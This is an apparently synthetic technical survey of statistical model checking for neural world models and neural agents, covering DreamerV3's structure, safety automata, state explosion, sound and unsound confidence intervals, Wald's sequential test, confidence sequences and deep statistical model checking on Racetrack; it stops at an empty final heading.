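# Statistical model checking of neural world models: sampled guarantees in place of exhaustive abstraction

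## World models, finite abstractions and properties over time

Statistical model checking (SMC) estimates how likely a system is to break a rule. An analyst runs the system many times in simulation and reports the fraction of runs that break the rule, with a margin of error. More recently, researchers have applied SMC to neural world models, which are neural networks that learn from experience to predict how an environment responds to an agent's actions. A stricter alternative is to build a finite model that covers everything the system could do and search all of it. This gives a proof rather than an estimate, but the finite model grows so fast with the size of the network that building it directly is infeasible for world models of current size.

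World models come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, collects rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Researchers usually describe the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state $s$ and action $a$, a probability distribution $P(s' \mid s, a)$ over the next state $s'$. An MDP does not specify how the agent chooses its actions. That rule is called the agent's policy and must be supplied separately.

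### Inside a world model

DreamerV3 is worth taking apart, because much of the safety work on learned simulators runs on it. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, trained it on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration, among them collecting diamonds in the game *Minecraft* from scratch. (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, have since presented a successor, Dreamer 4.) Its world model is a recurrent state-space model, and at each time step $t$ it does the following:

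- A sequence model updates the recurrent state, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$. This is a long vector of real numbers that summarises the history so far, including the last action.
- An encoder takes $h_t$ and the new observation $x_t$, typically a small image, and outputs a distribution from which the program draws the latent state $z_t$. The latent state is a list of categorical variables, each with a fixed number of possible classes.
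- A dynamics predictor outputs a distribution over the same latent state from $h_t$ alone, without the image.
- Prediction heads read $h_t$ and $z_t$ and output the expected reward, whether the episode continues, and a reconstruction of the image.

Training pushes the dynamics predictor's distribution towards the encoder's. Once the two are close, the model can encode some real observations and then continue without images, drawing each new latent state from the dynamics predictor and feeding it back in. This produces a rollout, a trajectory simulated without further contact with the environment. In one demonstration, the model received five images and a sequence of actions and predicted the next 45 frames. DreamerV3's own policy, the actor network, learns entirely from much shorter rollouts.

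Fixing a policy removes the open choice from an MDP. Take the Atari game Seaquest, which Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, use as a test. The player steers a submarine that rescues divers on a limited supply of oxygen. The controller has 18 actions, and under the usual test settings there is a 0.25 chance at each step that the game repeats the previous action instead of the new one. Suppose that in some state the policy picks "up" with probability 0.9 and "fire" with probability 0.1, and that the previous action was "fire". The game then executes "up" with probability 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, and nothing remains to choose. In general

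$$P_\pi(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a),$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. A system of this kind, whose next state comes from a distribution that depends only on the current state, is a Markov chain. "Only on the current state" is a real condition. Had the previous action been "up", the figure would have been 0.925, so the previous action has to be part of the state.

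DreamerV3 meets the condition by construction. Its state is the pair $(h_t, z_t)$, and the actor's action distribution depends only on that pair. At each step, the program samples an action from the actor, computes the next recurrent state, and samples the next latent state from the dynamics predictor. The actor and world model therefore form a Markov chain when their weights are fixed. The weights must be fixed because every training update to either network produces a different chain.

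### Stating the rule

Model checking also requires a way to identify bad states. This is usually a formula Ψ built from labels, such as "hit" or "out of oxygen", that are true or false in each state. In *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) give a driving example in which Ψ requires the car to avoid collisions and to stop if the light is red. A world model's latent states have no labels, so Goodall and Belardinelli train an additional prediction head on labelled experience to output a cost for latent states that violate Ψ.

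A temporal-logic property is a precise statement about a whole trajectory, and the simplest is bounded safety. A run $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$ satisfies bounded safety, written $\square^{\le T}\Psi$, if $\Psi$ holds in every state. For a system that behaves randomly, the probabilistic form requires that runs starting from state $s$ satisfy the property with probability at least $1-\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the failure rate the user will tolerate. If $p$ is the true probability of failure, this means $p \le \Delta$.

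The horizon $T$ is part of the claim because $p$ depends on it. If each step carried an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision, $p$ would be about 3% over 30 steps, but a collision would be practically certain over the 27,000 steps that a Seaquest episode can last in the *RECREG* experiments.

Many rules do not fit this form, because no single state shows whether the agent has broken them. One of the Seaquest rules in *RECREG* is that the submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. A submarine on the sea bed with a diver aboard may be fine or may be late; it depends on when the diver came aboard. What does settle the matter is a finite stretch of history. Once 30 steps have passed since the pickup with no surfacing, nothing that happens afterwards can repair the violation. Such a stretch is a bad prefix, and a safety property is one where every violation has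 a bad prefix. ("The submarine eventually surfaces" is not a safety property. However long it has stayed down, it might still come up, so no finite run can refute the claim.)

A small automaton can detect bad prefixes. It has a finite set of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and incoming set of labels. For the diver rule it needs an idle state, thirty countdown states and a final "unsafe" state, 32 in total. Picking up a diver below the surface moves it from idle to "30 steps left". Each further step under water reduces the count by one, surfacing returns it to idle, and a step under water at "1 step left" moves it to "unsafe", where it stays. A second diver picked up during the countdown changes nothing, since the first deadline comes sooner and one surfacing meets both. The appendix of *RECREG* also gives 32 states, but the main text gives 31.

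Running the automaton alongside the Markov chain gives a larger chain, the product, whose states are pairs (state of the system, state of the automaton). Each product state records how many steps remain, so the rule about history becomes a rule about single states. Goodall and Belardinelli show in *RECREG* that the probability of satisfying the original property equals one minus the probability of ever reaching "unsafe" in the product. The same construction works for any safety property whose bad prefixes a finite automaton can recognise, so the checker only has to solve reachability problems.

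A bounded check still needs a long enough horizon. The diver rule cannot fail before step 30 if the rollout starts from a fresh pickup, or before step 40 if the pickup happens ten steps in. The *RECREG* experiments use a 50-step horizon for this property.

### Covering every behaviour

For a Markov chain with a modest number of states, we can easily compute the exact probability of reaching an "unsafe" state within $T$ steps by applying the matrix of transition probabilities about $T$ times. A world model has no such matrix because part of its state is continuous.

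The classical remedy is an exhaustive abstraction, a finite model that covers every behaviour of the original system, so that what one proves of the model holds of the original. To build one, an analyst divides the state space into finitely many cells and works out which cells the system could enter in one step from any point inside each cell, with upper and lower bounds on the probability of each transition. The analyst includes every transition that the calculation cannot rule out, so the finite model may contain behaviours that the original lacks, and these cause false alarms. But if an unsafe state is unreachable in the abstraction, it is certain to be unreachable in the system, with no sampling error.

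Early work on shields, components that replace an agent's risky actions with safer ones, relied on models of this sort. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli describe a classical shield's "safety abstraction" as the minimum environment dynamics needed for a safety guarantee. Designers often build this abstraction from prior knowledge and pessimistic assumptions. Goodall and Belardinelli argue that this limits the approach to known environments or simple rules.

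The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, since $k$ cells along each of $d$ dimensions make $k^d$ in total. A crude hand-made model of Seaquest might track depth, horizontal position and oxygen at 20 levels each, which gives 8,000 states, or 256,000 when combined with the 32 states of the diver automaton. Any laptop can handle that many. Adding five enemies, each in one of 400 positions, raises the count above $10^{18}$. This problem is called state explosion, and it was known long before anyone tried to check neural networks.

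For a world model it is far worse. In the first version of DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe, the latent state consists of 32 categorical variables with 32 classes each. The number of combinations is

$$32^{32} = 2^{160} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{48}.$$

The exact figure depends on the version of the paper. In a later revision, Hafner and colleagues vary the number of classes with network size, from 16 to 96, and the default network has 64. If the default network still has 32 variables, the count rises to about $6 \times 10^{57}$.

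All of this leaves out the recurrent state, which had between 256 and 4,096 real-valued units in the first version and has 8,192 in the revised default. Splitting each unit's range into two pieces, positive and negative, is surely too coarse to prove anything useful, yet it would already give the smallest of these networks $2^{256}$, or about $10^{77}$, cells, and the 4,096-unit one about $10^{1233}$.

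A trained model probably visits only a small fraction of these combinations, but an exhaustive abstraction has to cover every one it can reach. To keep training stable, DreamerV3 mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into every categorical prediction, so each of the 32 classes keeps a probability of at least 0.01/32, or about 0.0003, whatever the network outputs. Every one of the $10^{48}$ combinations can therefore come next from every state, even if some have a probability as low as $10^{-112}$. An abstraction that recorded only which latent states can follow which would rule out no transitions, so it has to record probabilities as well. There are too many combinations to give each its own abstract state. The analyst can merge them into larger cells, but larger cells give looser bounds, and past some point the bounds no longer separate a safe policy from a dangerous one. A workable abstraction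 therefore needs a small number of cells that still give informative bounds.

### Sampling instead

SMC does not need the finite model. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) describes it as, at its core, Monte Carlo simulation, in which one draws random runs from a compact executable model, scores each run, and computes an average and a confidence interval from the scores. The simulator only has to hold the current state, so its memory use does not grow with the number of states.

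A neural world model suits this well because it is a compact program that produces a next state on demand. To check the diver rule, each run starts from a given latent state with the automaton idle. Each step draws an action, computes the next state, reads the labels and advances the automaton. The run ends with a score of 1 if the automaton reaches "unsafe", or 0 after 50 steps without reaching it. If 120 runs out of 10,000 reach "unsafe", the estimate of $p$ is 1.2%. The 10,000 runs take at most 500,000 steps of the network, whether the latent space has a thousand states or $10^{48}$. There is also no need to build the product chain, because the automaton is a counter updated during each run. This difference in computation is why Goodall and Belardinelli, in their 2023 work on shielding with DreamerV3, sample rollouts rather than check the model exactly.

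The method dates from the early 2000s. Younes and Simmons (2002) treated verification as a hypothesis test, drawing runs until there was enough evidence, at a chosen error rate, to decide whether the probability was above or below a threshold. Hérault and colleagues (2004) estimated the probability itself, using a number of runs set in advance by the desired accuracy. Sen, Viswanathan and Agha (2004) studied black-box systems that the analyst cannot run at will, so verification must rely on a fixed batch of recorded runs. According to Budde and colleagues, state explosion motivated the method from the start. They list later applications in hardware, biology and cybersecurity.

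They also distinguish SMC in this original sense from "model-based SMC", in which the analyst first learns a system's transition probabilities from simulated runs and then analyses the resulting table. That table takes memory quadratic in the number of states. Checking a neural world model falls between the two. The model is learned from data, but it is a network rather than a table, and the runs come from it. The estimate therefore describes the network, and describes the real environment only as far as the network predicts it correctly.

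An exhaustive abstraction of the same network would share that last weakness, but sampling also has weaknesses of its own. If one trajectory in a million ends in "unsafe", a sound abstraction must include it, whereas 10,000 sampled runs will miss it about 99% of the time. An abstraction can also leave the choice of action open and so cover every policy at once, while each batch of runs tests only the policy that produced it. What does sampling give up, and how much of that can better statistics, better models or a partial abstraction recover?

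## What a sampled guarantee says

In the diver example, 120 bad runs out of 10,000 gave an estimated failure rate of 1.2%. Another 10,000 runs of the same policy in the same world model might give 1.1% or 1.3%, so someone who has promised a rate below 1.5% needs to know whether the true rate in that model could plausibly be above that limit. An interval around the estimate answers this if the method used to compute it produces intervals that contain the true rate as often as the stated confidence level, but several popular methods fall short of that level.

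### The procedure and its promise

With the policy, world model, start state, horizon and property fixed, let $X_i$ be 1 if run $i$ fails and 0 otherwise. If $k$ of $N$ runs fail, the estimated failure probability is the sample mean $\hat p = k/N$, and a statistical method computes an interval $[l, u]$ from $k$ and $N$.

The runs have to be independent, which is harder to ensure on a cluster, even if the simulator draws fresh random numbers each time. A diver run that reaches "unsafe" can end at step 30, while a safe one lasts all 50 steps. If the analyst spreads the work over many machines and counts the runs that have finished after ten minutes, failures will be over-represented because they finish sooner. D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues (2014) warn of this selection bias in *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, and their tool PLASMA balances its load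 to avoid it.

"95% confidence" describes the procedure, over many uses. Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, in *PyDSMC*, a Python tool for checking neural agents, put it in these terms: of all the intervals that the tool returns at this level, 95% contain the true value. Statisticians call this fraction the coverage. It can depend on $p$, which nobody knows, so a sound method has to reach the stated level whatever $p$ is:

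$$\Pr\nolimits_p\left(l \le p \le u\right) \ge 1-\delta \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1].$$

Here $\delta$ is the allowed chance of a wrong result, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence. If the interval is also at most $2\varepsilon$ wide, the result is called "probably approximately correct" (PAC).

A sampled guarantee does not give the probability that a single result is correct. Once the runs are over, $p$, $l$ and $u$ are all fixed numbers, and the interval either contains $p$ or misses it. To say that $p$ lies in this interval with probability 95%, the analyst would need a prior distribution over $p$ from before the runs. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) avoid such Bayesian intervals in *What Are the Odds?* because they see no way to justify a prior for a general system. A laboratory that checks 200 policies with sound 95% intervals should therefore expect up to ten wrong intervals,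 and the output will not show which ones they are.

### How many runs

The simplest sound method goes back to a bound that Okamoto proved in 1959 and Hoeffding later generalised. It limits the chance that the sample mean exceeds $p$ by $\varepsilon$ or more. For any $\lambda > 0$, Markov's inequality gives

$$\Pr(\hat p - p \ge \varepsilon) \;\le\; e^{-\lambda N \varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda \sum_i (X_i - p)}\right].$$

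Because the runs are independent, the expectation on the right is a product of $N$ equal factors, and a lemma of Hoeffding's bounds each factor by $e^{\lambda^2/8}$. The whole bound is then $e^{N\lambda^2/8 - \lambda N \varepsilon}$. It is smallest at $\lambda = 4\varepsilon$, where it equals $e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. The same bound holds for estimates that are too low, so an error of $\varepsilon$ or more in either direction has probability at most $2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this to at most $\delta$ and solving for $N$ gives

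$$N \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the number of runs is $3.689 / 0.0002$, which rounds up to 18,445. With a 50-step horizon, these runs take at most 922,250 network steps.

The number of states does not appear in the formula. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) compares this to an opinion poll, whose precision depends on how many people are asked and not on the size of the country. Raising the confidence by lowering $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.001 only about doubles the number of runs, to 38,005, but ten times the precision takes a hundred times the runs.

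Okamoto's bound is looser than necessary, though, because it uses the same margin for every $p$, and that margin has to hold at $p = 1/2$, where the count of failures varies most. The Clopper-Pearson interval works directly from the binomial distribution. Its upper end is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or fewer failures in $N$ runs would have probability $\delta/2$, and its lower end is the value at which $k$ or more would. For the diver example it runs from about 1.0% to 1.4%. Okamoto's bound on the same 10,000 runs gives a range of 0 to 2.6%, which is too wide to guarantee a failure probability of at most 1.5%. Budde and colleagues calculate that even in its worst case, with half the runs failing, Clopper-Pearson needs only 9,701 runs for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. People often call it the "exact" interval, but it is conservative, with coverage frequently above the stated level.

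The case that matters most for safety is the one with no failures at all. If the failure rate is $p$, then $N$ clean runs in a row have probability $(1-p)^N$. An analyst who only wants an upper limit can rule out every $p$ for which this is below $\delta$, which leaves

$$p \;\le\; 1 - \delta^{1/N} \;\approx\; \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

At 95% confidence the numerator is almost 3, so 3,000 clean runs give an upper bound on $p$ of about 0.001 (0.000998). The two-sided interval assigns half of $\delta$ to the lower end, which is zero anyway, so its upper end is higher, at 0.00123. The analyst has to choose between the one-sided bound and the two-sided interval before sampling. Okamoto's two-sided bound on the same runs is 0.025, about twenty times looser than the two-sided interval. A bound of one in a million would take three million clean runs. At such rates an absolute error of 0.01 is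 meaningless, and the error has to be relative to $p$, as the discussion of rare unsafe events explains.

### Intervals that are wrong too often

Most textbooks teach a different interval. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent draws approximately follows a bell curve, which suggests the Wald or normal interval

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/N}.$$

The Wald interval is easy to compute and usually narrower than Clopper-Pearson, but its normal approximation is bad when $p$ is near 0 or 1. If $p = 0.001$ and $N = 1{,}000$, about 37% of batches contain no failures. In those batches, $\hat p$ and the estimated standard error are both zero, so the "95% interval" is the single point 0, which excludes $p$. The true coverage is therefore about 63%.

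This case is realistic. Gros and colleagues demonstrate their tool on an agent that crosses a grid among moving obstacles. For the collision probability, they report a normal-approximation interval from 0.0 to 0.0 and list 1,000 runs as enough for the target precision. Those figures are rounded, but even if all 1,000 runs were collision-free, the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval would still reach 0.37%.

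Relatives of Wald's interval, such as the Wilson, Agresti-Coull, arcsine and logit intervals, reach the stated coverage only on average over all values of $p$ between 0 and 1, according to Meggendorfer and colleagues. A safety analyst cares about values of $p$ close to zero, so good coverage at $p = 0.4$ doesn't help much. The 2024 paper counts the Wilson interval with a continuity correction, which widens it slightly, among the sound methods. Budde and colleagues, who include all three of that paper's authors, later classified the corrected interval as unsound because its coverage dips slightly below the stated level at high confidence and extreme $p$.

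Budde and colleagues tested normal intervals on 44 benchmark instances in which each run returns a reward, repeating the whole procedure 5,000 times on each. Nominal 95% intervals from 1,000 runs had coverage below 95% by a statistically significant margin on 10 of the 44. The lowest coverage was 91%, which many users would accept. Coverage was far lower on a small hand-made chain in which one run in a thousand earns a very large reward. The normal interval from 500 runs of that chain contained the true average only about 39% of the time. A normal interval doesn't account for a rare event that is absent from the sample, so this coverage matches the chance of seeing the rare run at least once, $1 - 0.999^{500}$.

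A survey of current tools' default methods for estimating probabilities found that some tools take a fixed number of runs and report the precision, while others take a target precision and use it to determine when to stop.

| Tool | Fixed number of runs | Fixed precision |
|---|---|---|
| C-SMC | Okamoto: sound, wasteful | none |
| COSMOS | Clopper-Pearson: sound | Chow-Robbins: unsound |
| FIG | Wilson: unsound | repeated Student's t: unsound |
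| HYPEG | none | repeated Student's t: unsound |
| MODES (earlier version) | Okamoto: sound, wasteful | Chen: no full proof |
| MultiVeStA | none | Chow-Robbins: unsound |
| Plasma Lab | Okamoto: sound, wasteful | Okamoto: sound, wasteful |
| PRISM | Student's t: unsound | repeated Student's t: unsound |
| SBIP | normal: unsound | Okamoto: sound, wasteful |
| SMC Storm | none | Chen: no full proof |
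| UPPAAL SMC | Clopper-Pearson: sound | repeated Clopper-Pearson: unsound |

(Student's t is a variant of the normal interval for small samples. Chen's method passed every numerical test in the survey but lacks a proof for $p$ near 1/2.)

Five of the eight tools with a fixed number of runs use a sound method, and three of those five use Okamoto's. Of the ten tools with a fixed precision, only two are provably sound, and both use more runs than necessary. In their survey, Budde and colleagues recommend Clopper-Pearson in both settings and advise against using Okamoto's bound for probabilities at all. For runs that return a reward or a cost, they prefer the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which requires known limits on what a single run can return. They rebuilt MODES to follow these recommendations.

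The habit persists in PyDSMC, which still defaults to the normal family even though Hartmanns is an author of both the tool and the survey. Gros and colleagues chose this default because these methods are the de facto standard and need few runs; Clopper-Pearson took about twice as many in their experiments. They call the sound methods the better choice for safety-critical uses, and a user can switch them on with a flag. A world model takes little compute to run, so doubling the number of runs should be acceptable.

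### Stopping when the interval looks narrow

In the table, UPPAAL SMC uses Clopper-Pearson in both columns, but only the first is sound because of the stopping rule. A natural way to reach a target precision is to recompute the interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough. With the normal interval, this is the Chow-Robbins method. But the interval's width depends on the number of failures. With Clopper-Pearson and a target of $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a batch with no failures stops after 183 runs, while a batch with one early failure continues to about 275. Batches that happen to have few failures therefore stop sooner, which biases the procedure towards samples that make the policy look safer than it is.

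In the benchmark tests by Budde and colleagues, Chow-Robbins was right significantly less than 95% of the time on 16 of the 44 instances, and only 72% of the time on the worst one.

An ordinary interval has its stated coverage only at a sample size chosen before the analyst sees any data. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) describes peeking at the data to choose the sample size as a well-known form of "p-hacking". If an analyst computes a 95% interval for each of ten separate batches, at least one interval will miss the true value about 40% of the time. If the analyst instead rechecks a single growing batch, the data overlap, so the chance of a miss rises more slowly, but it does not level off. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, prove that for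 the usual intervals, including Clopper-Pearson, there are values of $p$ and $\delta$ for which an analyst who keeps checking is certain to reach an interval that misses, and could stop there.

One remedy is to fix the number of runs in advance and not look at the results until all of them are done. The Clopper-Pearson interval is widest when half the runs fail, so the analyst can calculate the number needed for that worst case, which is 9,701 in the example above. MODES now does this. When $p$ is small, this method takes many more runs than necessary, and a two-step version avoids much of the excess. Suppose the analyst wants $\varepsilon = 0.002$, for which the worst case takes roughly 240,000 runs. The analyst instead allots a fifth of $\delta$ to a first batch of 1,000 runs, finds 12 failures, and concludes at 99% confidence that $p$ is below about 2.4%. A second batch, sized for a failure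 rate of 2.4% instead of 50%, needs only about 25,000 runs. It uses the rest of $\delta$, so the two error allowances add up to the original 5%.

### Wald's sequential test

Often nobody needs to know $p$ precisely. The question is whether the policy meets the requirement $p \le \Delta$, and for that Abraham Wald devised a test in the 1940s that looks after every run and is still valid. The sequential probability ratio test compares two hypotheses on either side of the threshold. In the form that D'Argenio and colleagues give, applied here to failures, $H_0$ is that the policy is too dangerous, $p \ge p_0 = \Delta + \varepsilon$, and $H_1$ is that it is safe enough, $p \le p_1 = \Delta - \varepsilon$. After $n$ runs with $k$ failures, the analyst computes how much better $p_1$ explains the data than $p_0$ does:

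$$R_n = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{k} \left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-k}.$$

The test stops as soon as $R_n \ge (1-\beta)/\alpha$, when it accepts $H_1$, or $R_n \le \beta/(1-\alpha)$, when it accepts $H_0$. Otherwise it takes another run. Here $\alpha$ is the tolerated chance of passing a dangerous policy, and $\beta$ is the tolerated chance of failing a safe one. Later sections use $\alpha$ for the model error per step.

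With $\Delta = 1\%$, $\varepsilon = 0.5\%$ and $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$, the thresholds are 19 and 1/19. Each clean run multiplies $R_n$ by about 1.01, and each failure divides it by 3. A policy that never fails passes after 292 runs. Each failure adds about 109 to the number of clean runs needed, and if three failures occur within the first 37 runs, the test ends and the policy is judged too dangerous. If $p$ is really 0.5%, the test takes about 580 runs on average by Wald's approximation. Estimating $p$ to within the same half a percentage point takes 73,778 runs with Okamoto's bound. Part of the gap arises because Okamoto's bound is loose, but deciding whether $p$ is above or below $\Delta$ is also easier than estimating it.

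The drawback is the indifference region between $p_1$ and $p_0$. If $p$ lies there, either verdict counts as correct. For example, a policy with a true failure rate of 1.2% breaks the 1% requirement, but the test may pass it without violating its guarantee. A smaller region requires more runs, because rates just above and just below the threshold produce nearly identical data. To avoid an indifference region, an analyst can instead compute a sound interval and answer "yes" if all of it lies below $\Delta$, "no" if all of it lies above, and "unknown" otherwise.

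Wald's thresholds are also only approximate, because the exact values are laborious to compute. They guarantee an error of at most $\alpha/(1-\beta)$, not $\alpha$. In an example from *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010), targets of 0.2 and 0.1 gave guaranteed errors of 0.222 and 0.125, though the actual rates in 10,000 simulated tests were lower, at 0.175 and 0.082. The gap between target and guarantee widens with $\beta$. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)* (2026) gives a bound of 0.0625 for $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.20$. Raising the upper threshold to $1/\alpha$ brings the guarantee back to $\alpha$. In the worked example, the threshold goes from 19 to 20 and a policy that never fails needs 297 runs instead of 292, so there is little reason not to make the change.

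### Confidence sequences

Wald's test gives a verdict. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every run, and the analyst may look at all of them and stop whenever they like. The difference from ordinary intervals is where the words "for every $n$" stand. An ordinary interval $C_n$ satisfies

$$\text{for every } n: \quad \Pr(p \in C_n) \ge 1-\delta,$$

while a confidence sequence satisfies

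$$\Pr(\text{for every } n: \; p \in C_n) \ge 1-\delta.$$

In the second case, a single error probability $\delta$ covers the whole infinite sequence. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to Darling and Robbins in 1967 and shows that this guarantee is equivalent to correct coverage under every stopping rule.

The crudest method divides $\delta$ among the looks. The first look gets $\delta/2$, the second $\delta/6$, the third $\delta/12$ and so on, for a total of $\delta$. This treats each look as a new experiment and ignores the data that the looks share.

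A better construction uses betting. For each candidate value $q$, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit and bets on the outcome of each run at odds that would be fair if $q$ were the true failure rate. If $q$ is the true rate, no strategy makes money on average, and by a theorem of Ville's, the chance that the gambler's fortune ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the analyst rejects every $q$ for which the fortune has ever reached 20, and the remaining values form a 95% confidence sequence. Wald's ratio $R_n$ is the fortune of a gambler who always bets as if $p_1$ were the true rate. Kueffner and colleagues let the gambler adjust the bets based on the runs so far.

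If the gambler starts with no opinion about $p$ and sees $n$ clean runs, the fortune against $q$ is

$$\frac{1}{(n+1)(1-q)^n}.$$

After 3,000 clean runs this exceeds 20 for every $q$ above 0.37%. The ordinary two-sided interval gave 0.12%, so the freedom to stop at any time costs a factor of three here. For mid-range values of $p$ the cost is lower. Howard and colleagues put it at less than double the usual width, and one of their formulas, adapted to yes-or-no runs, gives

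$$\hat p \pm 0.85\sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln(2n) + 0.72\ln(10.4/\delta)}{n}}.$$

At $n = 18{,}445$ and $\delta = 0.05$ this is $\pm 0.016$, where Okamoto's bound gives $\pm 0.01$.

The one-sided zero-failure bound needs no correction for repeated checking. An analyst can recompute $1 - \delta^{1/n}$ after every clean run and stop at any time, as long as they keep the last value once a failure occurs. The bound fails only if the initial streak of clean runs lasts until the bound drops below the true failure probability $p$, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. In betting terms, this is equivalent to staking everything on a clean run each time and losing it all at the first failure.

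*Confidence Horizons* (2026) also covers "asymptotic" confidence sequences, the counterpart of intervals based on the central limit theorem. Their guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, so at small $p$ they can fail for the same reason as Wald's interval. They are useful when the data have no known bound, but that advantage doesn't apply to runs that return only 0 or 1.

### Properties without a time limit

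So far, every run has ended with a definite yes or no because it stops after a horizon of $T$ steps. Without a horizon, sampling can't always settle whether a run will ever break the diver rule. A run that reaches "unsafe" has broken it, but one that hasn't done so after a million steps may still fail later. Kueffner and colleagues reduce the difficulty to a coin tossed forever. The probability of eventually seeing heads is 1 if the coin has any chance of heads and 0 if it has none. No finite number of tails can rule out a tiny chance of heads, such as one in $10^{50}$, so after any finite sequence of tails the answer could still be 0 or 1.

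The analyst therefore has to assume something about the system. Daca and colleagues assume that every possible transition has probability at least $p_{\min}$, a known value. In their example, a run of a Markov chain either reaches a target state or ends up moving between two other states, $t$ and $u$. If there is no way out of that pair, the probability of reaching the target is 0.5. A hidden exit from $u$ to the target, however improbable, would raise it to 1. But if $p_{\min} = 0.01$, the run would have at least a 1% chance of taking an exit each time it visited the state with that exit. After 500 visits to each state without leaving the pair, the chance of having missed an exit is at most $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. The run can then stop, and the analyst counts that risk toward $\delta$.

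Other methods require more information: the full graph of which states can follow which, how quickly the effect of the chain's starting state fades, or both the number of states and $p_{\min}$. These last two quantities give a bound on the necessary run length that is exponential in the number of states. Checking a property over a fixed horizon requires only the ability to run the system.

These methods are poorly suited to world models. DreamerV3 gives each possible next latent state a probability of at least about $10^{-112}$, and with a minimum that small, the 500 visits would become more than $10^{112}$. The method also relies on runs returning to exactly the same state, but a recurrent state made of hundreds or thousands of real numbers may never repeat exactly. Because the method has to store every state it has visited, sampling would no longer use little memory.

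The unbounded question may not be useful for such a model. Any latent state can come next, so if each recurrent state has at least one latent state that the model labels as a violation, an endless rollout will reach a violation with probability 1 under any policy. The probability of a violation can therefore differ between policies only when $T$ is finite.

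## Sampling with neural agents and inside learned world models

The intervals and tests described so far need only a simulator and a fixed rule for choosing the next action, so they still apply when that rule is a trained neural network. Researchers first applied SMC to neural agents in hand-written simulators, where the agent was the only learned part. Later work replaced the simulator with a learned world model and repeated the check before each of the agent's actions.

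### The network as an oracle

*Deep Statistical Model Checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2020) starts from a complete, hand-written MDP and a separately trained network. Deep SMC uses the network to choose actions, whereas many model checkers that simulate an MDP choose them uniformly at random. At each step, the tool passes the current state to the network, receives an action, and draws the next state from the MDP's probabilities for that action. It continues until it can decide whether the run satisfies the property. Together, the network and the MDP form a Markov chain, which the tool can sample without examining the network's internals.

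A network can output an action that isn't available in the current state. When this happens, Gros and colleagues send the run to an extra "stalled" state that it never leaves. Falling back on the best available action would hide a fault in the network, which the check is meant to find.

*Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022) gives the full experiments on Racetrack, a pen-and-paper game in which a car has to cross a grid from a starting line to a goal line without hitting a wall. A small neural network, with 15 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units, picks one of nine accelerations at each step. The road is slippery, so the acceleration has no effect with probability 0.2. Training gave the networks 100 points for reaching the goal and took away between 20 and 50 for a crash. Gros and colleagues chose these numbers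 because they made training work. With a larger penalty the networks learned to stand still or drive in circles, and with a smaller one they learned to crash early. The training score is therefore a poor guide to the crash probability, which has to be checked separately.

For every cell of each map, they started the car at rest in that cell and estimated its probability of crashing to within 0.01 at 95% confidence. With hundreds of cells, some estimates will be off by more than 0.01, but that hardly matters for a danger zone many cells wide. On the smallest map, the crash probability was mostly below 0.1. On the other two, it exceeded 0.5 over large areas, even though these were the best networks that training had produced.

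The maps also showed faults that the training score did not. Between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes, one network's average score rose slightly, but its chance of reaching the goal from an area near the start fell below 0.25. Another network began every training episode on the starting line of a ring-shaped track. It happened to find the route along the bottom first and never explored the top during training.

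In a stress test, half of all accelerations failed instead of a fifth. Some crashes are unavoidable on such a road, so Gros and colleagues also computed the best achievable chance of reaching the goal with an exact model checker, which could still handle this map. The network came close to this optimum only near the goal line. They needed the exact result to separate failures caused by the network's decisions from those caused by the road conditions.

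Making the grid up to five times finer in each direction increased the MDP to almost 150 million states but barely increased the number of runs per starting cell. The time per cell grew in proportion to the size of the map, since the car needs more steps to reach the goal on a finer grid. The number of runs depended more on how well the network was trained. A few runs were enough for badly trained networks, which crashed almost every time, and for well-trained ones, which almost always reached the goal. Half-trained networks needed the most runs because their success rates were closer to one half. The whole study still used 158,377 hours of processing time, largely because it repeated the check from every cell of every map.

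### Thresholds and training curves

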